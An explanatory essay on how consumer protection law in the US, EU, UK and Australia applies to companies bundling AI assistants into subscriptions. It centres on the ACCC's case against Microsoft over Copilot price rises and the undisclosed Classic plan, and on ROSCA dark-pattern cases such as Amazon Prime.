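# Consumer protection law and the pushing of AI assistants onto users

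## What does it mean to push an AI assistant onto users, and which laws apply?

Consumer protection law governs how businesses treat people who buy things for private use. For example, it bans false claims about price and some kinds of pressure selling. Legislators wrote much of it with shops, advertisements and doorstep salesmen in mind, but in general terms, so it also applies to software.

An AI assistant is a general-purpose AI system that a company offers to consumers, on its own or inside another product, and that answers questions, writes or carries out tasks on request. Many people seek one out, but many others first encounter one because a company added it to something they already used, such as an office suite, search engine, phone or messaging app. Adding an assistant is not illegal in itself, and users welcome much of the new software they receive without asking. The complaints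 are about companies that make users worse off for refusing, hide the way to refuse, or provide no way to refuse. "Coercive deployment" is a useful name for these practices but not a legal category, so a regulator who objects must show that a particular act broke a particular rule.

### Six ways of pushing an assistant

The acts in question differ a good deal:

1. Raising the price at renewal, with AI included. A household pays $70 a year for an office suite, and the next renewal notice puts the price at $100 and mentions a new assistant.
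2. Offering no version without AI. Someone shopping for a photo editor finds the assistant in every plan on sale.
3. Adding AI to a running contract. Five months into a prepaid year, a note-taking service builds in an assistant and amends its terms to suit.
4. Switching it on by default. After an update, an email program summarises every incoming message until the user finds the setting that stops it.
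5. Making it irremovable, or prompting again and again. A messaging app has an assistant button that nobody can delete, or a weekly pop-up offers "Yes" and "Not now" but never "No".
6. Widening what it may do on the user's behalf. An assistant that used to draft replies starts sending them, or gains the power to order groceries on a stored card. It has then become an AI agent, a system that takes actions for a user with little or no approval of each step.

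One product launch can combine several of these. The Australian regulator's proceedings against Microsoft over its Copilot assistant began with a renewal at a higher price, which raises the further question of whether the customer could have kept a plan without AI. What users lose also varies. They lose money when a price rises, but may lose only attention or personal data when someone else switches on an assistant. That difference matters in law because most of the tests below depend on a consumer's decision about buying, paying for or keeping a product, and a free feature that appears automatically may not prompt one.

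### The American tests: deception and unfairness

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal enforcer of consumer protection law in the United States. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Deception and unfairness are separate grounds, though a practice may be both, as the Federal Reserve notes in its summary of the two standards.

The FTC's (1983) policy statement on deception still supplies the working test. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The Commission need not prove that anyone was misled. It looks at the overall impression, so accurate small print does not necessarily correct a misleading headline. A seller who makes the first contact by deception may have broken the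 law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

Suppose a renewal notice gives the new price of a subscription with AI but doesn't mention that a cheaper plan without it still exists. Materiality is easy to show, since the Commission presumes that information about cost matters to people. It is harder to decide whether a reasonable reader would take the notice to mean that there is no cheaper plan. Under the 1983 statement, an omission is deceptive only if it leaves the reader with a false belief, not merely because the missing information would have been useful.

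A practice can be unfair even if it deceives nobody. Under the test the FTC set out in a 1980 letter to two senators, the practice must cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Substantial injury usually means financial loss. A small loss to many people can be enough, so a modest price rise across millions of subscribers could qualify. Annoyance ordinarily is not enough, which excludes much of what people dislike about an assistant they cannot remove.

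The other two conditions give a company more room to argue. In weighing benefits, the Commission also counts what a remedy would cost society, including weaker incentives to innovate, and a company that bundles AI will surely argue that bundling is innovation. A subscriber who can cancel in two clicks and move to a rival can easily avoid the harm. Someone with ten years of documents in the service has a stronger case that the harm is hard to avoid, although the 1980 letter does not settle how much trouble a consumer must take to avoid it.

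The test is deliberately narrow. During the 1970s the Commission used its unfairness power to legislate against what it saw as breaches of public policy, which alarmed Congress. The 1980 letter and a 1994 statute that codified its principles restored the weighing of costs against benefits. The FTC (2003) says it then overcorrected, almost entirely avoiding the unfairness theory through the 1990s before taking it up again.

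The FTC enforces Section 5 against most businesses, and banking regulators, including the Federal Reserve, enforce it against the banks they supervise. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5, but state attorneys general can sue under similar state laws, and in many states consumers can too. A separate federal statute requires express informed consent to recurring online charges.

### The European Union's layered ban

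The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) covers what traders do before, during and after a sale. Like any directive, it requires each member state to write its rules into national law. It has several layers of rules, which are easiest to follow from the most specific to the most general.

The most specific rules are a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so nobody needs to show an effect on consumers. Two of the original entries bear on AI assistants. One bans demanding payment for products the consumer did not ask for (inertia selling), and the other bans persistent and unwanted solicitations by telephone, email or other remote media. The European Union's later *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) deals mostly with false environmental claims, but it added twelve entries to the list, which member states have had to apply since 27 September 2026.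 One bans presenting a software update as necessary when it only enhances functionality, and another bans concealing that an update will make a product work worse. A company that delivers an assistant in an update marked "required" now runs a risk that it did not run a year ago. But it could defend the label if the update also carries a security fix, because the update then does more than enhance functionality.

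The next rules cover misleading and aggressive practices. A misleading action gives false information or presents correct facts in a way that deceives. A misleading omission leaves out information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or supplies it too late or too obscurely. An aggressive practice uses harassment, coercion or undue influence in a way that significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice. The general clause covers conduct that the more specific rules miss. It applies when the trader falls short of professional diligence, meaning the skill and care that honest market practice or good faith calls for, and the practice materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour or is likely to.

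Outside the blacklist, a practice breaches the Directive only if it causes, or is likely to cause, the consumer to take a "transactional decision" that he or she would not otherwise have taken. This term covers decisions about whether, how and on what terms to buy a product, pay for it, keep it or dispose of it, or to use a contractual right over it. It also covers decisions to do nothing, such as letting a subscription renew.

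Member states enforce the Directive, and each chooses whether cases go to its courts or to an administrative authority. Each must let anyone with a legitimate interest, including competitors, bring a case. The court or authority can order a trader to stop a practice without proof of loss or intent. National consumer authorities coordinate on cross-border cases under an EU regulation. *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Commission has proposed to revise that regulation. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would repeal the Directive and re-enact its substance as a directly applicable regulation, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026).

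### The United Kingdom and Australia

The UK rules derive from the Directive and are now in the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, whose provisions on unfair trading apply to conduct from 6 April 2025. The Act uses the familiar categories of misleading actions, misleading omissions, aggressive practices, breaches of professional diligence and a blacklist, which has 32 entries. Some of the changes favour users who have been given an assistant they don't want. When a trader presents a product with its price, omitting the total price or the main characteristics is unlawful even if the omission would not have changed anyone's decision. The blacklist entry on persistent and unwanted solicitations now covers any means other than home visits, so it is harder to argue that a pop-up inside a program does not count.

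However, a breach does not by itself make the contract void. A subscriber who moved to a more expensive plan because of an unfair practice remains bound unless a right of redress applies. Those rights still come from regulations made in 2008, because the new Act's redress provisions are not yet in force.

Local trading standards authorities must enforce the Act in Great Britain, and the Department for the Economy does so in Northern Ireland. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may enforce it throughout the UK. The CMA can decide cases itself and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains in a note on the CMA's March 2026 guidance. Under that guidance, a business is as responsible for what an AI agent it uses does as for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent.

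Australia's central rule, section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law, bans conduct in trade or commerce that is misleading or deceptive, or likely to mislead or deceive. A person can breach it without intending to mislead, and silence can be misleading where the circumstances give people reason to expect disclosure. Other sections ban particular false representations, including ones about price. Courts can impose penalties for breaches of those sections, but not for a breach of section 18 alone. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces the law nationally, alongside state and territory agencies, and private parties can also sue.

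### Whose choice, and why the choice

Under European and British law, courts judge a practice by how it would affect the average consumer, a hypothetical person who is reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect. A court decides how this typical consumer would react and does not have to count how many customers misread a notice. If a company aims a practice at a particular group, or could foresee that a group is especially vulnerable to it, the court considers the average member of that group instead. American law has a similar "reasonable consumer" standard, under which a seller is liable if one of several reasonable readings of a claim is false.

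How much the average consumer is assumed to know about software can decide a case. Under the UK Act, the average consumer does not know what the trader has concealed, even if the information was available elsewhere. If a trader conceals a plan without AI, for example, the consumer is not assumed to have found it in the account settings. The CMA's guidance, *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), adds that the average consumer is unlikely to be a technical expert, and that unfamiliarity with technology may put the trader in a position of power.

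Nearly all these tests protect the consumer's decision, and the quality of the assistant hardly matters. A company may sell a poor assistant at a high price if it describes it honestly and leaves people free to decline, but it can lose a case over an excellent one if it misled people into paying for it. The FTC explained the reasoning in its 1980 letter. It described consumer choice as the force that normally governs the market, and said it brings unfairness cases to remove obstacles to that choice, not to "second-guess the wisdom of particular consumer decisions". Regulators are also poorly placed to judge whether a writing assistant is worth three dollars a month, since some subscribers use it daily and others never open it. The American weighing of benefits is a partial exception because it takes the product's value into account, and the blacklists are another because they apply whatever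 the consumer decided.

Competition law and data protection law can also apply when a company pushes an AI assistant onto users. Competition law protects rivalry between firms. If a company with market power sells one product only on condition that the customer takes another, which is called tying, the issue is whether this shuts out rival makers of assistants. A case can succeed even if every customer knew what was in the package. Data protection law governs personal information. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an assistant that reads a user's email needs a lawful basis for doing so, such as consent, whatever the assistant costs and however openly the company announced it. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive expressly leaves competition law unaffected, and the FTC's 1980 letter sets "unfair methods of competition" aside as a separate subject. The FTC, the CMA and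 the ACCC each enforce both consumer and competition law, whereas the EU and the UK have separate data protection regulators. One launch can therefore lead to separate consumer, competition and data protection investigations, with different things to prove in each.

### What counts as coercion

Coercion means something much narrower in consumer law than in the common complaint that a software company forced an assistant on its users. The leading American example is a 1961 case against the Holland Furnace Company, whose servicemen took customers' home furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy parts or services. The FTC treats such conduct as a form of unfairness. In the EU and the UK, coercion is one of the three kinds of aggressive practice, and the legislation in both mentions physical force in defining it. A short British government guide, *What businesses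 need to know about unfair commercial practices*, equates coercion with using or threatening physical force. That definition is narrower than the one in the UK Act, under which coercion "includes" force, and under the CMA's fuller guidance the pressure may be psychological.

Undue influence is a more promising route. It means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. The CMA gives the example of a mechanic who does more work on a car than the owner agreed to and keeps the car until the owner pays for all of it. *Understanding unfair commercial practices* gives a further example in which simply starting work without consent may be enough. A company that adds an assistant to a running subscription and then charges for it while holding the customer's files is in a somewhat similar position,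 though the comparison is weaker if the customer can download the files and leave. The CMA also lists an online cancellation process with repeated confirmations and needless warnings as potentially aggressive.

Without pressure of that sort, a higher price or an unwanted button is not coercion in the legal sense, even if the user felt they had little choice. The complaint then has to be that the company misled people about their options, fell short of professional diligence or, in the United States, caused a substantial injury they could not reasonably avoid. If the company was open about the change and customers could leave easily, they may have no claim under these general rules.

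## What happened when Microsoft added Copilot to its subscriptions?

In October 2025 the ACCC sued Microsoft in Australia's Federal Court over how it had told customers about Copilot, its AI assistant. Microsoft had added Copilot to the home versions of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and online storage, and had raised the price. It had also kept a version without Copilot at the old price, but did not mention that version in its notices to customers. The case is the most direct test so far of how open a company must be when it adds an assistant to something people already pay for. As of early December 2026 the court had not ruled. Italian and British regulators opened their own investigations in summer 2026, on somewhat different grounds.

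### What an Australian subscriber saw

The case covers two plans, Personal for one user and Family for up to six. Business subscriptions are outside it. The prices changed as follows:

| Plan and billing | Old price | Price with Copilot | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, yearly | A$109 | A$159 | A$50 |
| Personal, monthly | A$11 | A$16 | A$5 |
| Family, yearly | A$139 | A$179 | A$40 |
| Family, monthly | A$14 | A$18 | A$4 |

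When the ACCC announced the suit, it described the experience of one subscriber, who had bought a year of the Personal plan on 19 April 2024 and left automatic renewal on. On 31 October 2024 Microsoft announced in a blog post that Copilot would become part of both plans and that existing subscribers would pay more from their next renewal. On 9 January 2025 the subscriber received an email headed "Upcoming price change for your Microsoft 365 subscription". In it Microsoft explained that it was adding AI features and that the yearly price would rise to A$159 unless the customer cancelled or turned off recurring billing. In a second email, on 13 April, Microsoft repeated that it would charge A$159 unless the customer cancelled. The subscription renewed at that price six days later.

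The subscriber could have stayed at A$109 by moving to Classic, a plan for existing customers that had the same main applications without Copilot. But Microsoft offered the move only after customers opened the subscriptions page of their Microsoft account and selected "Cancel subscription". It had not mentioned the plan in the blog post or in either email. According to the ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025), the document that opened the court case, Microsoft also left Classic off the web pages where it sold the subscriptions.

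About 2.7 million Australians with automatic renewal received the first email between the end of October 2024 and the end of January 2025. Some of them discovered the cheaper Classic plan while trying to cancel. Information Age's *Microsoft 365 price hikes misled Australians, ACCC says* describes users complaining about the price increase that summer and sharing instructions for reaching Classic. The ACCC says it learned of the plan from consumer reports and discussions on forums such as Reddit.

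### Three options presented as two

The ACCC alleges that Microsoft made three false or misleading representations to these subscribers:

- They had to accept Copilot to keep their subscription.
- They had to pay the higher price to keep it.
- Their only choices were to accept both or to cancel.

It says all of them breached section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law. It also relies on three parts of section 29, which carry penalties, unlike section 18. Those parts ban false representations about the price of goods or services, the need for them, and the existence or effect of a condition or right.

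Microsoft never wrote that no other plan existed, so the ACCC argues that Microsoft conveyed this partly expressly, by describing two courses of action, and partly by implication, by omitting the Classic plan. To meet the condition for misleading silence, the ACCC also argues that subscribers could reasonably expect a notice about how to keep their subscription to include every way of doing so.

The second email's literal accuracy probably won't help Microsoft much, because Australian courts look at the overall impression on an ordinary, reasonable reader. It was true that a customer who did nothing would pay A$159, and that a customer who wanted Classic had to press "Cancel subscription" to reach it. But few people would read an invitation to cancel as directions for keeping what they had.

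The ACCC also alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid Classic to limit how many people chose it, knowing that many consumers were sceptical of Copilot. The ACCC can win without proving this. Proof would mainly affect the penalty, which has a maximum of at least A$50 million per breach.

The ACCC counts subscribers as having lost money only if they would have switched to Classic had they known about it, and it measures their loss as the difference in price. It believes there were many such subscribers, but others among the 2.7 million who received the first email will have wanted Copilot, or would have paid the increase rather than consider the alternatives. If all 2.7 million had paid the higher price for a year, the extra cost would have been between A$108 million and A$162 million, depending on the mix of plans.

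### An apology, then a defence

Microsoft (2025) apologised on 6 November 2025, ten days after the date on the ACCC's court document. It said it had fallen short of its own standards and "could have been clearer" in telling subscribers, not only those who had chosen to cancel, about the version without AI. Its email to Australian subscribers finally showed the two plans and their prices side by side. Subscribers who moved to Classic by 31 December 2025 would be refunded the difference in price from their first renewal after 30 November 2024. They did not need to do anything to stay on the plan with Copilot.

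Willing (2025), in *Microsoft's Refund Glitch Deepens Customer Trust Challenge Amid Australian Legal Action*, reported faults in the refund process on the day the emails went out. Customers had less than eight weeks to accept the offer and had to give up Copilot to get a refund. This condition roughly matches the ACCC's view of who lost money, but not fully, because someone who would have picked Classic in April 2025 and had since come to rely on the newer plan got nothing unless they switched back. Microsoft also warned that Classic might not receive new features.

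The ACCC welcomed the refunds, but the Australian law firm Maddocks notes that they were not part of a settlement and that the regulator continued to seek penalties, injunctions and other remedies.

Microsoft then filed a defence that was firmer than its apology. According to Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), Microsoft admits that it raised prices, that it sent the emails in the terms alleged, and that neither the emails nor the October blog post mentioned Classic. The defence does not necessarily contradict the apology, because a company can admit that it left something out and still deny that customers were entitled to be told.

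As part of its defence, Microsoft argues that delivering new technology as it becomes available is "the essence of a subscription software model", and that Copilot is a brand for a changing set of features rather than a separate product inserted into the bundle. It adds that, apart from currency adjustments, these were the first price increases for the two plans since it introduced them in Australia in about 2013 and 2014. These arguments may well explain why Microsoft added Copilot and charged more, but they don't explain why a notice about the change should leave out a way to avoid it. Maddocks makes much the same criticism.

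Microsoft's better argument is that Classic was a "retention offer". Many businesses save a discount for customers who are about to leave, and nobody expects a phone company to advertise that discount in every bill. On this view, the cancellation page was the right place to offer Classic. Microsoft describes Classic as a static product that would get no further AI updates and would eventually be withdrawn, so customers who took it were downgrading.

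The ACCC sees Classic as the subscription people already had. The disagreement affects all three alleged representations, because they concern what customers had to do to keep their subscription. If Classic was a continuation of that subscription, Microsoft misled customers. If it was a different and inferior product, keeping the existing subscription arguably did mean accepting Copilot and paying more. The ACCC appears to have the stronger case. At renewal, Classic offered customers the same applications at the price they had been paying, whereas an ordinary discount for departing customers doesn't usually let them carry on as before. The lack of future updates is a real difference, but Microsoft could easily have stated it in the email.

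The remaining arguments look weaker. Microsoft points out that the first email linked to information on managing a subscription, "including how to cancel", and that the second also mentioned managing the subscription. Such a general link gives little hint that a cheaper plan exists. Microsoft also argues that its Australian subsidiary, which it describes as a reseller, should not be held responsible for messages the American parent wrote. Even if that argument succeeds, the parent remains a defendant.

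On 16 January 2025, when Microsoft extended Copilot to subscribers worldwide, it published a blog post explaining that existing customers could switch to Classic for a limited time. Microsoft relies on that post and a support article from the same month, but neither can have helped an Australian who renewed in December 2024. The ACCC's example subscriber received the first email a week before the post and renewed three months after it, so Microsoft can at least say that the information was public by then. But the second email it sent that subscriber, in April, did not mention Classic. A court could treat the January material as relevant to how much harm followed without accepting that it corrected the emails, since few people check a company's blog before letting a subscription renew.

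Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle on liability and thinks the "retention offer" label may matter more to the remedy. This is one firm's reading of the court papers before trial. The court has not hinted at its view elsewhere. In November 2026, Carolino (2026) reported in *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft* that the court had rejected one man's claims over three emails from Microsoft, but that is a separate dispute.

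### The Italian and British investigations

The Italian Competition Authority (2026), which also enforces consumer law, announced on 26 June 2026 that it was investigating Microsoft's Irish and Italian companies for an unfair commercial practice. Italy's rules on such practices implement the EU Directive. The Authority suspects that Microsoft explained the price increase in fragments and did not make it clear enough that the subscription now included Copilot and Designer, an AI image tool. Consumers may therefore have been unable to judge whether renewing was worth the money.

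The ACCC says Microsoft told people about the AI features and led them to think they had to accept them, whereas the Italian Authority is concerned that people may not have understood they were now paying for AI. The Authority did not mention Classic when it announced the investigation. Microsoft appears to have put customers on the more expensive plan by default unless they exercised a right to withdraw, and the Authority says the way Microsoft communicated this may have been an aggressive practice because it unduly restricted customers' freedom of choice.

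The Authority has not yet said which kind of aggressive practice it is alleging. Undue influence is the most likely, but moving people to a higher price by default takes advantage of their inattention, which may not amount to the pressure that undue influence requires. To show pressure, the Authority might point to customers' dependence on their documents and on familiar software. If it succeeds, the decision would matter for many other companies, since so many subscriptions renew in the same way. A Microsoft spokesperson said that the company was committed to complying with Italian consumer law and would cooperate (Calatayud, 2026, *Microsoft Probed in Italy Over Pricing of AI Bundles*).

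The British case is closer to the Australian one. The CMA opened an investigation into Microsoft's Irish company on 27 July 2026, according to its *Microsoft* (2026) case page. It is examining whether Microsoft's messages before renewal were misleading, and whether customers received the key facts about the available plans and the difference in cost before they had to decide. The CMA is still gathering evidence and has made no finding. It plans its next update by the end of 2026.

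In Britain, existing subscribers received Copilot automatically from January 2025 and paid nothing extra until their current term ended. Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans* explains that Microsoft then moved them to the higher-priced plan. The consumer group Which? put the increase at £25 a year for annual subscribers and published instructions for going back to the Classic plan. A free period can make an assistant feel like a gift, and some customers will have forgotten by renewal that a charge was coming. It also let them try Copilot before paying for it, which Microsoft could fairly cite in its defence.

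More importantly, Microsoft had disclosed Classic publicly by the time Copilot reached Europe. In January 2025, heise online told German readers in *Microsoft 365 for private customers* that existing subscribers could switch to Classic for a limited period. It would therefore be harder to claim that Microsoft kept the plan secret from customers in Britain or Italy than from the first Australians to renew. But the CMA's questions focus on what customers were told before renewal, so a public blog post may not answer them.

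The CMA has not named the provisions it may use, and its options depend partly on when Microsoft sent its messages. Any sent before 6 April 2025 fall under the older regulations of 2008 rather than the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. Even for later messages, the Act's stricter rule on omitting a product's total price or main characteristics may be of limited use, because a notice can describe the Copilot plan and its price while leaving out a different, cheaper plan. The CMA would then have to show that the omission was likely to change what the average consumer did. New rules for subscription contracts would not help the CMA either, because they are not due until spring 2027, according to TLT's *CMA launch consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions*.

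### New Zealand and the United States

New Zealand subscribers had much the same experience as Australians, but the official response was very different. In November 2024 the watchdog group Consumer NZ showed its readers how to reach Classic through the cancellation screens and called the automatic upgrade unethical. In January 2025 it formally complained to the Commerce Commission, the national regulator. The Commission wrote to Microsoft but decided not to investigate, which frustrated Consumer NZ, as it had argued that the conduct could breach the country's Fair Trading Act.

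New Zealanders got the refund anyway. On the day of its Australian apology, Microsoft (2025) sent them an almost identical email with the same choice of plans. The ACCC's lawsuit is the obvious explanation, given the timing, though Microsoft did not say so. TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes to 365 users over confusing software tiers* noted that prices had also risen in Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand, but that it was unclear whether Microsoft would make a similar offer there.

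In the United States, private lawyers have taken up the complaint. ClassAction.org's *Microsoft 365 AI Price Hike Arbitration* (2026) invites subscribers in 13 states and the District of Columbia to join if they renewed after 1 November 2024 and would have chosen the cheaper plan. Microsoft's terms require customers to settle disputes before a private arbitrator and to give up class actions, so the lawyers are using mass arbitration, in which hundreds or thousands of people file individual claims over the same issue at once. They suggest a claim could be worth $500 or more under some state laws. The page is recruitment material from lawyers who will be paid only if they win, and no arbitrator has yet tested its allegations.

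### If Microsoft had withdrawn the Classic plan

The Australian claim, as the ACCC has pleaded it, would almost certainly fail if Microsoft had never created Classic, or had closed it before writing to anyone. The ACCC says each of the three representations was false because Classic was available. Without Classic, customers really would have had to take Copilot and pay more, or leave. There would also be no financial loss, because the ACCC measures it against the Classic price. Yet Microsoft could have sent the same emails, and subscribers would have paid the same higher price for the same assistant. Those who disliked it would have been worse off, since even the people who started to cancel would have found nothing cheaper.

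If Microsoft had sent a notice in January and withdrawn the Classic plan in March, the notice would still have been misleading when it went out, and a customer could have missed the chance to switch before then.

The theory therefore protects people from being misled about their options but doesn't require companies to offer any. If the ACCC wins, a cautious company could either advertise its version without AI or withdraw it. A company with strong rivals would hesitate to withdraw a retention offer, because it could lose customers who would otherwise have stayed. Microsoft may have less reason to hesitate. When announcing the suit, the ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, said that the Office applications are essential to many people and have few substitutes as a package, so many would not cancel lightly. That helps to explain why the alleged concealment could work so well, but the lack of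 substitutes does not itself breach the provisions the ACCC relies on. The CMA has a separate competition inquiry into Microsoft's business software.

The Italian case depends less on the existence of Classic. Even without a plan that excludes AI, customers could fail to understand that a price increase pays for it, and Microsoft would still be moving them to a more expensive subscription by default. But much of the Authority's complaint is about poor communication, and one clear, timely email explaining the new features, the new price and how to leave might resolve most of it. Neither regulator has centred its case on the separate question of whether Microsoft's contracts allowed it to change the product and the price in the first place.

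The Australian theory applies even when the price doesn't change. If a company added an assistant at no charge and told users they had to accept it, while quietly keeping a version without it, that statement would still be false. A regulator could seek an injunction and perhaps a penalty. Refunds would be hard to justify, however, because by the ACCC's measure a person who pays the same amount has lost nothing, even if they wanted the software without AI.

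## What have the big subscription and dark-pattern cases established?

The ACCC's claim against Microsoft relies on general bans on misleading customers. The United States has such bans too, but it also has a statute on online sellers treating a customer's failure to say no as agreement to pay. Regulators have used it against several of the largest subscription businesses. The statute matters for AI assistants because companies usually sell the paid ones as subscriptions that renew automatically.

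Most of the cases involve dark patterns, interface designs that lead people into choices they would not otherwise make. The four best-known cases are not about AI assistants, but a company could use many of the same screens to sell an AI upgrade by changing a few words.

### The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act

In a negative option, the seller treats the customer's silence as agreement to be charged. Book clubs, for example, announced each month's title and mailed it to anyone who did not decline. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining negative option billing*, notes that the FTC also counts automatic renewals and free trials that turn into paid plans as negative options. The FTC regards negative options as lawful and often useful, since few people want to reconfirm every subscription every month. The legal disputes are about what the seller must tell the customer first and how easily the customer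 can cancel.

Congress passed the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, known as ROSCA, in December 2010. A Senate investigation had found that three companies were enrolling online shoppers in membership clubs just after they bought something from another retailer. The retailer passed on the card number, so the shopper never typed it in for the club. ROSCA banned that transfer. It also imposed three duties on anyone who charges consumers through an online negative option, now in the U.S. Code's *Negative option marketing on the Internet* (2021):

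1. Disclose all material terms clearly and conspicuously before obtaining the consumer's billing information.
2. Obtain the consumer's express informed consent before charging the account.
3. Provide simple mechanisms for stopping recurring charges.

A seller that fails to meet any one of these requirements has broken the law, whether or not it meant to mislead anyone. But ROSCA doesn't limit what a subscription costs or contains, and it doesn't require a company to offer a second plan. It applies only where there is a charge, so it doesn't cover a free assistant that appears in a messaging app.

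The FTC and state attorneys general can enforce ROSCA, but consumers cannot sue under it. ROSCA lets the FTC seek civil penalties for a first offence, which Section 5 of the FTC Act generally does not.

### How Amazon signed people up for Prime

The fullest test of ROSCA so far is the FTC's case over Prime, Amazon's paid membership for faster delivery and other benefits. The FTC sued in June 2023, and its *Amended Complaint* (2023) named three executives as well as the company. The *Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington describes the Prime screens in detail.

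Customers usually saw several offers to join Prime while they were buying something else. On one version of a checkout page, an orange button labeled "Get FREE Same-Day Delivery" enrolled the customer in Prime, even if they then abandoned the purchase. The only other way forward was a link that read "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery". Amazon charged enrolled customers' cards on file, either at once or after a free trial. The final checkout page offered a 30-day free trial, and customers who clicked on it and changed their minds had to find a small "Delete" link.

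Cancelling Prime took longer than joining. Amazon internally called its online cancellation process "Iliad". Pressing "End Membership" only started the process, and members then had to confirm on three more pages. The first promoted Prime, the second offered other payment plans, and only the button on the third ended the membership. Members could also cancel by phone, email or online chat, but few did.

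The FTC found internal documents in which Amazon staff discussed people joining without knowing it. One called unintentional enrolment "an unspoken cancer". Several employees testified that the problem affected only a small number of customers, and Amazon had a team working to reduce customers' frustration.

### What the court decided, and what it left to a jury

On 17 September 2025, shortly before the trial, the judge ruled on the points that the evidence could settle without a jury.

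Amazon argued that ROSCA did not cover Prime because customers accepted the offer once, by clicking a button, and each later payment merely carried out that agreement. The court disagreed, reasoning that Amazon treated members' silence as acceptance by billing them until they cancelled, and that each payment was like a separate contract for another period. Courts had already reached similar conclusions about other subscriptions, including Adobe's, so a company selling an AI subscription that renews automatically has little chance of avoiding ROSCA with this argument. The court in Amazon's case did not say that a renewal needs fresh consent, which would make automatic renewal impossible. It also had no reason to consider a renewal that brings a new assistant and a higher price.

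The judge also ruled for the FTC on when Amazon disclosed Prime's terms. Amazon had collected customers' billing details on the page before the terms, or had used a card saved on an earlier visit. It argued that it obtained consent to *use* the card only after disclosing the terms. The judge rejected this argument because ROSCA requires companies to disclose the terms before they obtain billing details. A company may offer to fill in a stored card, but only after customers have seen the terms.

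This part of the ruling could affect AI upgrades a good deal, because a company that adds an assistant to an existing product often already has the customer's card. On the court's reading, the company cannot charge the stored card when the customer clicks "Upgrade" and explain the renewal terms only on the next screen. Stating the price and renewal terms first, then asking whether to use the stored card, identified by its last digits, should be enough. However, this is one trial judge's reading of the statute. Other courts need not follow it, and Amazon gave up its right to appeal when it settled.

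The judge left the more familiar questions to the jury: whether Amazon had disclosed the terms clearly, whether customers had given express informed consent, and whether cancelling was simple. The court said that "clear" means reasonably understandable and "conspicuous" means readily noticeable, both judged from the view of a reasonable consumer who sees the whole transaction. The FTC had surveys suggesting that many people joined by accident. Amazon had evidence that shoppers who see an orange trial button beside a grey "No Thanks" link are likely to know what the button does. The judge thought a reasonable jury could believe either side.

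On cancellation, the judge adopted Amazon's definition of "simple" as "readily understood or performed", but did not accept that Amazon's phone and chat options necessarily met it. If a reasonable consumer would not know a method exists, a jury could decide the company has not provided it. The FTC could therefore use the low number of people who cancelled by phone or chat as evidence against Amazon.

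The judge also ruled that two of the three executives would be personally liable if Amazon was, because they had authority over the screens and had repeatedly received reports of the problems. The FTC did not have to prove that they personally believed the design was deceptive. The judge left the third executive's liability to the jury.

### The $2.5 billion settlement

Amazon settled on 25 September 2025, before the jury reached a verdict, so the case ended without a decision on whether its best-known screens were unlawful. The company agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. This was the third ROSCA case in which the FTC had obtained a civil penalty. The agency estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million consumers. The settlement contains no general admission of wrongdoing, and Amazon said that it and its executives had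 "always followed the law", as Fortune (2025) reported.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2025) requires Amazon to give customers a clear button for declining Prime and to mention Prime on the button for joining. The sign-up page must show the price and say that the membership renews. Members must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join, without a difficult or confusing process. Amazon must also give them a simple way to avoid an increased charge, which would matter if it raised Prime's price to pay for an AI assistant. But cancelling would probably count as a simple way, so the order does not guarantee anyone the old plan at the old price. The order binds only Amazon, and only for Prime and its successors.

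The refund rules are meant to identify people who had not wanted to join. Customers who enrolled through one of the disputed screens and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12 months were due automatic refunds of their fees, up to $51. People who used up to ten benefits could file a claim. A regulator could do something similar for an AI upgrade, since the company will often know who has opened the assistant. But low use is only rough evidence, because some people agree to subscriptions and then forget about them.

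### Epic Games, Adobe and Uber

The FTC can act against dark patterns without ROSCA, as it did against Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. The FTC alleged that confusing and inconsistent buttons made players buy virtual items by accident, such as when waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview an item. Epic saved card details by default, and for a time children could spend money without a parent's approval. It also allegedly locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies.

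The Epic case mostly involved single purchases, so the FTC relied on unfairness under Section 5. Unauthorised charges fit that test well because customers lose money and cannot easily avoid a charge they do not expect. In December 2022 Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds, separately from a $275 million penalty over children's privacy. The order bars Epic from charging people without their affirmative consent. The settlement creates no binding precedent, but the same theory would also cover an AI image tool that sells credits one batch at a time through a badly placed button.

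The Justice Department sued Adobe, which makes Photoshop, in June 2024 after a referral from the FTC. It alleged that Adobe steered customers towards a preselected annual plan that was billed monthly. Adobe displayed the monthly price prominently but allegedly put the early termination fee in small print or behind icons and links. In the first year, that fee was half of the remaining payments. The government also alleged that Adobe made cancelling slow and difficult.

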